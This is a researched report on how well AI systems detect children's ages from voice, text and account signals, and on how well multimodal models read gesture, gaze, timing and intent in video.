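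The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview, and its successor, gpt-audio. These are small or ageing models, and newer ones may do better. For each recording, the researchers asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. They asked each question three times.

The five studies varied the kind of speech, its length and the background noise. The two classroom studies also compared audio with transcripts. In the table, the first number is the share of valid answers that wrongly put the child's age over 13, and the second is the share that put it over 18.

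| Recording | Gemini | GPT-4o Preview | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% / 9.5% | no usable data | 23.8% / 12.0% |
| Spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% / 4.8% | no usable data | 39.5% / 22.5% |
| Scripted, nine noise conditions | 6.1% / 5.9% | no usable data | 17.4% / 9.3% |
| Classroom, 30 seconds | 11.6% / 1.5% | 2.5% / 0.2% | 5.0% / 0.8% |
| Classroom, cut to 6 seconds | 15.5% / 10.9% | 42.5% / 40.0% | 29.7% / 16.0% |

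No regulator has set an acceptable error rate, so the researchers chose their own limits of 5% for the question about age 13 and 1% for the question about age 18. Of the 12 combinations of model and study with usable data, three met the 5% limit and two met the 1% limit. These tests were lenient because the oldest child was about 11, so none was close to either age.

Gemini's age estimates rose with the children's true ages in all three Kids Voice Assistant studies. But on the scripted clips its mean absolute error was 1.5 years, while guessing seven for every child would have given an error of 1.1 years. A constant guess does well here because all the children were between 5 and 10, so an average error means little without knowing the range of ages in the test. Gemini's average estimates for individual children ranged from 3.3 to 13.3 years.

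Many voice products still give the language model only a transcript of the user's speech. On the 30-second classroom recordings, average age estimates were lower from audio than from transcripts, by 2.2 years for Gemini, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 7.0 for Nemotron, and closer to the truth in each case. Gemini and GPT-4o placed the child over 13 in 51.7% of answers from transcripts, compared with 11.6% and 2.5% from audio. Cutting the transcripts to six seconds of speech made the estimates worse for two of the models, raising Gemini's average from 11.3 to 16.2 years and Nemotron's from 14.9 to 22.4.

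Sound did not always help. On the six-second clips, GPT-4o judged the child to be over 13 in 12.0% of its answers from transcripts and 42.5% of its valid answers from audio. However, it gave a valid answer to only about a third of the audio queries.

### Failures that gave no warning

Stewart and colleagues' first results for Gemini were wrong because of a fault in Google's client library, the software that packages a recording and sends it to the model. Gemini estimated the age of the 5- to 10-year-olds at 36.8 years on average and described their voices as having the resonant pitch of mature adults. Such libraries convert sound into text characters for transmission, but this version did it twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string of characters instead of the recording. It still returned a confident estimate for 70 of the 84 scripted clips. With a corrected version of the library,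 its estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

The researchers spent months testing whether recording quality or background noise was the cause. Those experiments could not have found the cause, because every recording went through the same faulty library. The researchers eventually found it by capturing the output data.

In May 2026, during the study, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. The old model had answered most questions about the 30-second classroom recordings but refused most questions about the scripted clips. The new model was asked 924 times whether a child was over 13 and 924 times whether a child was over 18, and it refused to answer every time. When asked for an age, it sometimes replied that it was ready to help and requested the clip the researchers had just sent. The researchers can't rule out that the audio never reached the model.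 A company that had tested its age check on the old model could not have relied on those results for the new one.

The models also gave contradictory answers. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), a model classified a speaker as over 18 but not over 13. This explains how Gemini's error on the scripted clips could be higher for 18 than for 13. Nemotron classified the speaker as over 13 in 39.5% of its answers on the spontaneous clips, but its age estimates were above 13 for only 8.9% of the same clips. The contradiction was reversed with six-second transcripts, where its estimates averaged 22.4 years but it classified the speaker as over 13 only 1.2% of the time. Nemotron's settings included some randomness, which would account for a few percentage points of difference but not for the 30-point gap on the spontaneous clips.

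None of these failures produced an error message, so Stewart and colleagues recommend testing the whole path from recording to answer and repeating the test on a schedule. They also found that a hosting platform had kept copies of the children's recordings without indicating this in its responses. They had the copies deleted.

### When the model gives no answer

When the model refuses or the connection fails, a product still has to treat the user as either a child or an adult. A fail-safe product assumes the user is a child, and a fail-open one assumes an adult. This choice greatly changes GPT-4o's error rate on the six-second classroom clips. Of 750 attempts at the question about 13, 259 produced a valid answer, and 110 of those were wrong. The error rate is 42.5% counting only valid answers, 14.7% if every missing answer counts as "child", and 80.1% if it counts as "adult". gpt-audio never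 judged anyone's age, so its error rate is 0% if missing answers count as "child" and 100% if they count as "adult".

More than half of GPT-4o's missing answers were technical errors, many caused by limits on how fast the researchers could send requests. The 80.1% therefore partly reflects how they ran the experiment, but a busy product could run into similar limits.

Stewart and colleagues caught many of the contradictions with a rule that passes a speaker as over 13 only if the model answers that the speaker is over 13 and also estimates an age of 13 or more. The rule cut the error rate on audio to below 3% in ten of the 12 combinations. The other two were both Nemotron's, with error rates of 6.6% on spontaneous speech and 13.8% on the short classroom clips. The rule works less well on text, where Gemini still passed 41.3% of short transcripts. Every speaker in the study was under 13, so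 a model that called everyone a child would have had a perfect score, and the results don't show how many adults the stricter rule would mistake for children.

### Trying again

A child blocked by an age check can often try again, so the error rate per answer understates the risk. In the study with background noise, Gemini wrongly placed the child over 13 in 6.1% of its answers, and the researchers asked about each child 27 times (three times in each of nine noise conditions). If every query carried the same independent risk, about 82% of the children (1 − 0.939^27), or about 23 of the 28, would have passed at least once. In the study, 19 of them (67.9%) did.

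The total number of errors is the same in both cases, so the errors must be concentrated among fewer children. Some children passed repeatedly, while others had little chance of passing on any try. With only 28 children, chance would produce a shortfall as large as Gemini's about one time in 20. Nemotron's results are much harder to explain by chance. At its error rate of 17.4%, independent errors would have let more than 99% of the children through at least once, but five of the 28 never passed.

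The 250 classroom pupils had three tries each, and the errors clustered in the same way. Gemini's error rate on the short clips was 15.5%. If the errors had been independent, 40% of the children would have passed at least once and 6% would have passed on most tries. The actual figures were 32% and 12%.

Clustering limits what a product can gain by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer. With Gemini, a majority vote would have stopped every child in the noise study, because none passed on most of the 27 queries. On the short classroom clips, it would have let through 12% of the children with Gemini and 38% with GPT-4o. The classroom study used one clip per child, so the repeated errors could come from the child's voice or from what the child said in those six seconds. A child who tried again would say something new. If the clip misled the model, a new attempt would succeed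 more often than these repeated queries suggest.

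## Can a chatbot tell that it is talking to a child?

In tests on invented conversations, a good system identifies about nine in ten children from what they write. It also mistakes some adults for children, and on a service with few young users, those adults could outnumber the children it finds. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT also considers how and when someone uses an account, but the company's public descriptions of it give no error rate.

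### What a conversation gives away

People rarely tell a chatbot how old they are, but they mention details that suggest their age, which are implicit age cues. For example, someone who has double maths before lunch, or whose mother takes the phone away at ten, is probably a child. Phrasing and choice of topic are weaker cues, since plenty of adults write carelessly and play the same games as teenagers.

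A cue may describe someone other than the person typing. A father who wants help explaining fractions before his daughter's test tomorrow will mention school, homework and perhaps her bedtime. A woman may describe how other girls bullied her when she was 13, and a novelist may paste in a page of teenage dialogue. A program that counts school words would classify all three as children.

Even a cue that does describe the user often fits several ages. A nursing student has exams, a teacher's day follows a school timetable, and a 23-year-old who lives at home may have a curfew. Several cues together are more informative than one, so a system has to collect them over a whole conversation. Short texts contain few cues, and in the voice tests by Stewart and colleagues, the models often got a child's age wrong when the transcript was short.

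### A test with no stated ages

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, measured how well software handles these difficulties. They created 8,328 synthetic multi-turn conversations in Chinese and labelled each speaker as under 18 or an adult. In 4,338 of them, the speaker wants help with a personal problem adapted from anonymised requests for counselling. The other 3,990 are about study, with topics from 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations. The researchers deliberately made the adults hard to tell from children. Some are young adults with problems much like a teenager's, and others are preparing for university or professional exams.

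The researchers trained their system on 5,830 conversations and used another 833 to choose between versions of it. All of these conversations state the speaker's age or stage of life. The 1,665 test conversations never do, and they come from different scenarios, so a system that had only learned to look for phrases like "I'm in year 9" would find none.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in two ways. The direct method was a single careful prompt explaining that cues can concern other people and that evidence can conflict. The structured method made the model fill in a form before it decided. For each cue, the model had to identify whom it described and give a short supporting quotation from the conversation. It also recorded what the speaker wanted, how they described themselves, what they did and what limited their time. A school assignment or a steady adult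 responsibility outweighed mood and style, which counted only if several signs of that kind agreed. The software also supplied up to three similar conversations from the training set for comparison, but the model could not use them as evidence about the current speaker.

A second model, DeepSeek-V3, analysed the errors and proposed changes to the form and its instructions. The researchers' software kept a change only if it improved at least one measure on the 833 conversations without making the main measures worse. Over three runs, it kept 11 of the 25 proposed changes.

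For comparison, Zhang and colleagues retrained two other models on the same conversations: Chinese-RoBERTa, an older language model, and Aegis-Guard, which Nvidia built to detect harmful content. In the table, recall and the first precision column are the researchers' averages over three runs, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Method | Children found (recall) | Adults taken for children | Precision, half of users children | Precision, 5% of users children |
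|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-RoBERTa | 64% | 31% | 67% | 10% |
| Aegis-Guard | 53% | 6% | 90% | 31% |
| Aegis-Guard, structured | 73% | 12% | 85% | 24% |
| Gemini, direct | 88% | 18% | 83% | 21% |
| Gemini, structured | 90% | 6% | 94% | 43% |

The structured method mainly reduced the number of adults mistaken for children, to about a third of the number with the direct prompt. Precision rose from 0.832 to 0.936, while recall rose only from 0.882 to 0.904. Much of the gain in precision came from the similar conversations and the other background material, such as rules about timing. Without them, recall rose slightly to 0.923, but the system mistook 14% of adults for children. With Aegis-Guard, however, the structured method found many more children but also mistook twice as many adults for children.

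The system sometimes missed children even when a conversation stated an age or life stage. Zhang and colleagues published full records of two runs on the 833 conversations of this kind. The final versions mistook no adults for children, but they missed 7% and 10% of the children. The researchers had selected those versions for their scores on the same conversations, so the figures are more likely to understate the errors than to overstate them.

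Real users would probably be harder to classify in some respects. In the conversations about study, a program labelled speakers by the level of the course, so anyone working through a school textbook counts as a child. A system can get these labels right by recognising the textbook, but on a real service this shortcut would misclassify parents, tutors and teachers as children. Invented speakers may also hint at their age more regularly than real ones, who can talk about a football match for an hour without giving any sign of it.

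### How people do on the hardest conversations

The researchers also gave 40 of the test conversations, chosen to be difficult, to 50 adults aged 20 to 30 with no special expertise. The readers were right 72.6% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 83.4% on the ten easiest conversations and 54.8%, little better than chance, on the five that the researchers considered borderline. Accuracy was also higher when readers were more confident, at 79% when they were most confident and 55% when they were least confident.

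On the same 40 conversations, the structured method got 24, 31 and 26 right in its three runs, an average of 67.5%, compared with 92% on the full test. An average from a large test can therefore hide how badly a system does on ambiguous conversations. The spread between runs also shows that the system may judge the same user differently from one run to the next.

The readers did much better as a group than individually. The majority was right on 33 of the 38 conversations without a tie, which suggests that most of the texts contained enough evidence but individual readers overlooked or misjudged it. The two ties, each split 25 to 25, both involved children.

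### When most users are adults

The structured method found about 753 of the 833 children in the test. Since 93.6% of the speakers it flagged were children, it must also have flagged about 52 of the 832 adults, or 6.2%. Its precision would be lower on most general-purpose services, because children make up a smaller share of their users than the half they made up in the test.

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 500 of them (5%) are children. At the same error rates, the structured method would flag 452 of the children and 588 of the 9,500 adults, so only 43% of the people it flagged would be children. The direct prompt would flag 441 children and almost 1,700 adults. For 90% of the people it flagged to be children, the structured method would have to find the same 452 children while mistaking only about one adult in 190 for a child.

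Ordinary adults are probably easier to recognise than those in the test, many of whom were designed to resemble teenagers. If the system mistook only 1% of adults for children, precision in the same example would be 83%. Synthetic conversations can't show which figure is closer to the truth, so a developer would need to measure the error rate on its own users before acting on the flags.

A system can also avoid some of these errors by not guessing everyone's age. Zhang and colleagues treat whether to guess as a separate decision and wrote 480 requests to test it, half of which called for a guess. A request calls for one if it concerns the speaker's likely age, school stage or risks as a child, but a discussion of education does not. Several weak signs together may justify a guess, but a single mention of school does not. The researchers wanted to avoid profiling people needlessly, but such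 a filter could also improve precision. If 30% of the conversations that passed the filter were with children, rather than 5%, the structured method's precision would be about 86%, provided that the remaining adults were no harder to recognise.

The filter also makes mistakes. On the 192 requests kept for the final test, the first version recognised 71.5% of the cases that called for an inference, and the revised version recognised 86.1%. About 18% of the inferences the revised version started were unwarranted. If the same rates applied to one product and the two steps failed independently, the whole system would find about 78% of the children (0.861 × 0.904) instead of 90%.

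### OpenAI's age prediction

A company that runs a chatbot has more evidence than the text of one conversation, because it can observe an account for months. OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user discusses.

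OpenAI doesn't explain how the model weighs these signals. Hours of use are plausible evidence, since a pupil's account may be quiet during lessons and busy with homework in the evening, but a teacher's account could look much the same. Topics present the same problem as in the earlier example of the father and the fractions. The prediction is also about the account rather than the person typing, so a child who borrows a parent's phone would be using an account with an adult's history.

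A user who gave an adult's date of birth can still get the version for teenagers. Age predictions can change over time, so this may happen to someone who has had the adult version for months. The account stays active, and the owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

OpenAI chose to treat users as children when it is unsure of their age. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this in September 2025, before the system existed, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, and added that the company might ask for identity documents in some cases or countries. In January OpenAI repeated that it applies the safer version when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Zhang and colleagues' system does the opposite and labels a speaker an adult when the evidence is insufficient. The researchers stress that this label does not verify adulthood and that a real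 product could ask the user or be more cautious.

Because few users are children, most of the doubtful cases are likely to be adults, so much of the inconvenience of the fail-safe rule falls on them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were classed as teenagers during the rollout and worried that correcting the mistake would invade their privacy. It does not establish how common this was.

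An adult in this position can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction but never the selfie or document. A selfie is quick, but face software often misjudges the age of people close to 18. OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once the owner has verified it, so if a 16-year-old passed the face check by mistake, the user's later behaviour would no longer trigger a correction.

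OpenAI has called the version for younger users ChatGPT for Teens since 18 August 2026. It automatically gives this version to anyone it estimates to be under 18 and anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The version limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play, and adds study tools and parental controls. It launched worldwide on free and paid personal plans, though the full launch in Australia was due in September (MacRumors, *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts*, 2026). The help page warns that age prediction "is not perfect" and that not every account can use the verification process.

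### The 12% figure

The only public figure for the system's accuracy comes from a leak. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults. OpenAI was then planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text conversations. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The same error rate across all of them would have given about 12 million access to the adult version, though not all of them would necessarily have used it. OpenAI told the Journal that its age prediction performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

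The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI measured it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says the rate was roughly 12% "at times", so it may have been higher or lower in other tests and may have changed since. The reports do not give the ages of the children tested or explain how OpenAI knew them. If OpenAI relied on teenagers who had given their real age at sign-up, the test would have left out those who had lied. Age prediction most needs to find these teenagers, and they may use ChatGPT differently.

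The reports also did not give the share of adults taken for children, and without it the 12% is a poor measure of the system's quality. Zhang and colleagues' direct prompt missed 12% of children too, and mistook 18% of adults for children, but the two tests were very different and the match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence.

If OpenAI was already treating doubtful users as children when it measured the 12%, the system was confident that those children were adults. In that case, a more cautious default would not have caught them unless OpenAI also demanded more confidence before treating anyone as an adult. OpenAI dropped the adult mode in late March. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) lists among the reasons an error rate "exceeding 10%", the risk to minors, and investors' alarm at illegal images generated by a rival chatbot, Grok.

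### What other companies do

Other platforms use methods similar to ChatGPT's. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* groups it with the models YouTube uses to infer viewers' ages from their behaviour, and TechRadar reports that Meta's Instagram has a similar tool. The industry calls the technique "age inference" or "age prediction", and both terms refer to software that guesses age from behaviour without checking a document or a face.

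Anthropic has a simpler rule. Only adults may use its chatbot, Claude, and users confirm when they sign up that they are 18 or over. In a post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers flag anyone who gives an age under 18 in a conversation, that it disables accounts confirmed to belong to minors, and that it was developing another classifier for subtler signs. Its help page, *Age assurance on Claude*, now refers more broadly to "signals" and "indicators of minor activity" without listing them. Users who lose an account can recover it by passing a check with Yoti, an age-verification company, which accepts a selfie, an identity document or its own app. A July 2026 change to Anthropic's privacy policy also allows it to request age or identity checks through Persona, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

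An adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a child may lose access to Claude until they prove their age, whereas OpenAI would only restrict their use of ChatGPT. Anthropic's flags may also be wrong more often. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from a US organisation that rates media for families, notes that relatively few teenagers report using Claude directly. With fewer children among the users, adults would make up a larger share of those flagged, even if both companies' classifiers had the same error rates. Anthropic therefore has more reason than OpenAI to require strong evidence before it acts, but doing so would let more children go unnoticed. Neither company states on its help page how much evidence it requires.

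Besides these account checks, a chatbot can adjust its replies to the person it seems to be talking to. Businesses that build products on Claude may change many of its default settings, for example to allow violent scenes in fiction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how the model should behave, lets Claude depart from such a setting if "the user appears to be a minor". This judgement affects only the current conversation, so an adult mistaken for a minor loses much less than if their account were disabled.

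Assuming that the user is a child is not always the cautious choice, however. An adult who wants help writing an affectionate message to a 14-year-old would benefit if the chatbot assumed they were both 14. When content is directed at a minor, Anthropic's published instructions forbid Claude from making the request look safer by assuming that the user is also a minor.

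## Can AI systems read gesture, gaze and timing?

The best models of 2026 answer questions about filmed social situations roughly as accurately as people do. They are worse than people at judging when to speak, wait or hold back, and much worse at predicting whether someone is about to use a robot. Some plainly visible cues are also hard for them, especially where a person is looking.

### Three-second clips

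In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, a Johns Hopkins University study from early 2025, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues tested more than 350 image, video and language models on 250 silent three-second clips of two people. At least ten volunteers rated each clip from 1 to 5 on features such as how close together the people were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant the scene was. The volunteers largely agreed with one another.

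Most of these models can't hold a conversation, so instead of asking them the questions, the researchers used a probe, a simple formula that predicts the human ratings from a model's internal numbers. They fitted the formula on 200 of the clips and used the other 50 to check how closely its predictions followed the real ratings. A poor score means only that the formula could not extract the social information, which the model might still contain in a more complicated form.

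Many image models, which process stills, predicted ratings of the scene's size about as well as the agreement between raters allows. An image model also best predicted how close the people were and whether they faced each other. A language model given sentences that people had written about each clip did best on every social rating, such as whether the two people were communicating or acting together. On average, video models, which process motion, beat image models only on communication and the two ratings of emotion. Using seven stills instead of one improved the image models' predictions almost not at all.

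The language models had an advantage because the researchers had asked the caption writers to describe the people's actions and interactions. A caption containing the word "talking" nearly settles whether two people are communicating. Shuffling the words in the captions made little difference to most of the ratings, so the models' ratings probably depended largely on single words like this. Even so, most language models agreed with the raters less than the raters agreed with one another.

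According to Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues*, most of the models were openly available, some were several years old, and the study left out the latest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The study is a baseline for what vision software could extract from a short clip, and doesn't show how a current chatbot would answer the same questions. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) later improved most of the vision models by adding each person's position and facing direction in three dimensions.

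### Asking the models directly

In *Social Genome*, Mathur, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,486 four-option questions about 272 one-minute videos of people interacting. People chose the right answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 71.0% for GPT-4o.

By October 2026 the best model had caught up with people on a similar test. Hu and colleagues built PsycheMME from 630 recorded episodes, including vlogs, interviews and wearable-camera footage. It has 890 multiple-choice questions and 110 open-ended ones. Five researchers with psychology backgrounds all had to approve each question and its reference answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the 17 models tested, averaged 85.7% across eight abilities. Five people who each answered a random sample of 300 questions averaged 84.8%.

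| Ability | Questions | People | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini, reasons also graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is doing what, and to whom | 186 | 91.9% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| What someone thinks or feels | 320 | 82.8% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| What someone needs | 97 | 80.6% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| When to respond | 72 | 79.4% | 66.7% | 47.8% |
| What to say | 97 | 87.0% | 83.0% | 79.3% |
| What to do physically | 94 | 85.1% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
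| Using earlier interactions | 61 | 82.5% | 96.7% | 90.9% |
| Risk, consent and boundaries | 73 | 89.2% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| Average | 1,000 | 84.8% | 85.7% | 80.0% |

The timing questions are about whether to respond now, keep listening, wait or refrain. For example, if a woman frowns over a task but asks to finish explaining before anyone helps her, the right choice is to let her finish, although her frown alone might suggest she wants help at once.

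Gemini 3.6 Flash trails people by 13 points on timing, its largest gap on any ability. This gap is uncertain because there were only 72 timing questions, and the people answered just 35 of them. Allowing for the choice of episodes, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 77%. Of the other models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well. Claude Opus 5 answered 54% of the timing questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 49%. They trail people by 25 and 31 points, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

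People did almost as well on timing as on needs and on thoughts and feelings, whereas the models did far worse on timing. This suggests that debatable questions don't fully explain the models' errors, although people disagreed with the reference answer on timing a fifth of the time. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with at least five of the eight commercial models picking the same wrong option on 21 of the 72 questions. A vote among the eight was right 57.6% of the time, less often than the best model alone.

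PsycheMME does not report scores by the age of the people filmed, so it can't show whether models read children as well as they read adults.

### Right answers with weak reasons

The last column of the table is lower because it also takes account of the model's explanation. Hu and colleagues calculate the score for each question as

score = a × c × e × l ÷ 1.44

Here *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with half credit for an incomplete answer to an open question. *c* is 1 if the model gives an informative explanation and 0 otherwise. *e* measures how well the cues in the recording support the explanation, and *l* measures how coherent its logic is. Both are 1.2 for a strong explanation, 1.0 for an adequate one, 0.8 for a weak one, 0.5 for a contradictory one and 0 if there is nothing to assess. Dividing by 1.44, which is 1.2 squared, makes the highest possible score 1.

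On this scale, a correct answer earns only 69% if its explanation is adequate, and 67% if its logic is perfect but its support is weak. People's explanations did not count towards their scores, so their 79.4% on timing should be compared with Gemini's 66.7%, not its 47.8%.

Across all 17 models, 49.7% of correct timing answers had explanations that were weak or that the recording contradicted, compared with 7.6% of other correct single-choice answers. Among the eight commercial models, the figures were 39% and 3%. This suggests that models often picked the right moment by luck, or by a general rule about politeness, without noticing what made it right.

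Part of the difference may come from the grading. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, compared each explanation with a written list of cues, so it could have marked down explanations that cited real cues missing from the list. Pauses and changes of tone may be harder to list than words and gestures. But five psychologists reviewed 300 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 90% of them, and with 88% of those about timing, so bad grading is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

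### Scoring 64% without the video

Hu and colleagues also tested two small models on only the questions and answer options, without video or transcript. Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.0% this way, and 76.5% when it also had the video and transcript. MiniCPM-V4.5 rose from 57.2% to 69.7%. Both models could therefore get most of their score from the wording of the test alone.

A model can often guess which answer a considerate person would choose, because options like listening first or asking permission sound right in most situations, whatever the recording shows. This might help explain why Gemini did better than people on physical responses and on risk and consent.

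How much the video helps depends on the question. Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 points lower on questions about who was doing what when it had the transcript but no video. Replacing the video with one still from the middle lowered its score by only 4 points overall, but by 13 on who was doing what and 8 on timing. The drop on timing could be chance, although one would expect it if timing depends on how a scene develops.

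Information about the particular person also helped. On 40 questions about earlier interactions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.5% without the relevant history and 82.5% with it. An unrelated history raised the score only to 45%, so extra text alone did not account for the gain.

### Practice helped everything except timing

Hu and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3.5-4B, a still smaller model. They first used supervised fine-tuning, training the model on 3,657 separate questions with their answers. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each of 256 questions eight times and the training reinforced attempts that were correct and in the required format.

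| Stage | Average over eight abilities | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 40.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.6% | 31.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.2% | 34.7% |

The average score rose by 25 points, but timing fell from 29 correct answers out of 72 to 23, then recovered only to 25. A drop this small may be chance, but timing was the only ability that didn't improve, while the other seven all gained at least 14 points. Some of the overall gain may have come from learning the answer format, since a malformed answer scores zero, but that should have raised the timing score too.

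The result leaves open whether training can teach timing. The researchers reduced each training video to 32 small stills, which may have left out the pauses and glances that mark a good moment to speak. They also did not train a model mainly on timing. Mathur and colleagues had already found that showing models up to 16 worked examples made nearly all of them less accurate. They suggest that social reasoning has fewer explicit rules to pick up from examples than mathematics or programming.

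### Are unstated needs also hard?

The evidence that models are weak at recognising needs is less convincing. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were both right about 76% of the time, while people scored 80.6%, but on only 31 questions. Gemini's result also depended on the format. It scored 87.1% when choosing from a list of needs and 57.1% when describing the need in its own words, while Claude scored 75.8% and 78.6% respectively.

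Most of Gemini's trouble with the open questions came from incomplete answers. It earned half credit on 20 of the 35 questions and full credit on 10, while Claude earned full credit on 24. Across all the open questions in the test, Gemini's answers averaged 16 words and Claude's 52. Gemini usually identified part of what the person needed, so prompting it for more detail might have closed much of the gap.

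### Is this person about to use the robot?

A robot that offers things to passers-by has to judge whom to address before they reach it. Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026), in *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, tested this with recordings from Shelfy, a stationary robot that holds a tray. They chose 100 recordings of individual people. In 25, the person went on to take something from the tray or put something on it, and in 75 the person came close but did neither. Each recording stopped about a second before the action or the closest approach, and the task was to predict whether the person would use the tray within the next two seconds.

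The main score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.40 on this test.

| Who or what predicted | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | video | 71% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | video | 33% | 84% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | video | 35% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | video | 31% | 72% | 0.43 |
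| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one picture of the person | 58% | 56% | 0.57 |
| People | moving skeleton | 58% | 57% | 0.57 |
| ST-GCN | moving skeleton | 38% | 72% | 0.49 |

On the video, the best model did only slightly better than answering "yes" for everyone. Qwen3.8-Max found 21 of the 25 people who used the tray, but it also flagged 42 of the 75 who didn't. Letting it reason for longer raised its F1 to 0.51. The study's summary reports a gap of 0.2 between people and models, but that figure compares people who watched the video with a model given a single picture. When both are given the video, the gap is between 0.26 and 0.29.

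People who saw the full video scored 0.77, while those who saw only a moving skeleton over a still of the room scored 0.57. The full video helped because it also showed gaze, occupied hands and hesitation. ST-GCN, a model with about three million parameters that the researchers trained on skeletons from the same robot, did about as well as the best large model did on video. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored higher on one cropped picture than on the video. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because, when given a video, they often considered only whether the person was approaching, and in this test the people who didn't use the tray had also come close.

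The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and only 25 people used the tray, so small differences between models mean little. The inputs also differed slightly, because people saw a box around the person while the models received the person's coordinates in the last frame. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the models could pick out the right person when given a reference picture and still scored no higher than 0.53. Qwen3.8-Max was also too slow, taking 16 seconds per recording to predict something due within two seconds.

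### People shown as moving dots

Psychologists have long used point-light displays, which show a person as a few bright dots at the joints, to study how much people can learn from movement alone. The displays leave out the face, clothes and surroundings, yet most viewers recognise someone walking or dancing almost at once.

In *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) made 158 point-light displays of one person and 70 of two people interacting, and asked six models to choose the right description from three. Two human viewers were right about 93% of the time. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 37.6% on single people and 35.1% on pairs, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The paper describes all the models as above chance, but several scores were below it, including Gemini's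 29.1% for naming the actions of single people. Gemini's best score was 48.5%, for identifying the intentions behind interactions.

The models received only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each display, each 128 pixels wide and high. At 25 frames a second, that is about a third of a second of movement, too short to show a whole dance step. The comparison with people is fair only if the people saw equally little.

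Newer models seem to have made some progress with the dots. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), by several of the same researchers, includes an example in which Gemini 2.0 described a display as a constellation, while the Flash and Pro versions were much better at recognising a body. But tilting the picture by 20 degrees disrupted every model they tried, including Gemini 2.5 Pro in October 2025. No one seems to have published point-light results for the models of late 2026, so the near-chance scores may already be out of date. A robot will rarely see a display like this, but it may have to recognise someone's movements in the dark or from far away.

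### Visible cues that models still miss

PsycheMME and the robot study suggest that models can describe what people are doing but struggle to judge what will or should happen next. Gaze is an exception because models read it badly even though it is visible. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) reports how often people and models identified which of several objects a person was looking at.

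| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE, a specialised gaze program | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

As the title says, the models tend to go by the direction of the head. They would do well with a girl who turns to face her friend across the road, but could miss a sideways glance. GazeLLE had performed as well as people on an older test of internet photographs, perhaps because these offer other clues, such as a ball that everyone is watching. Speech and posture may likewise have contributed to the high scores for describing behaviour in PsycheMME, since they often show whom someone is addressing even when the eyes are hard to see.

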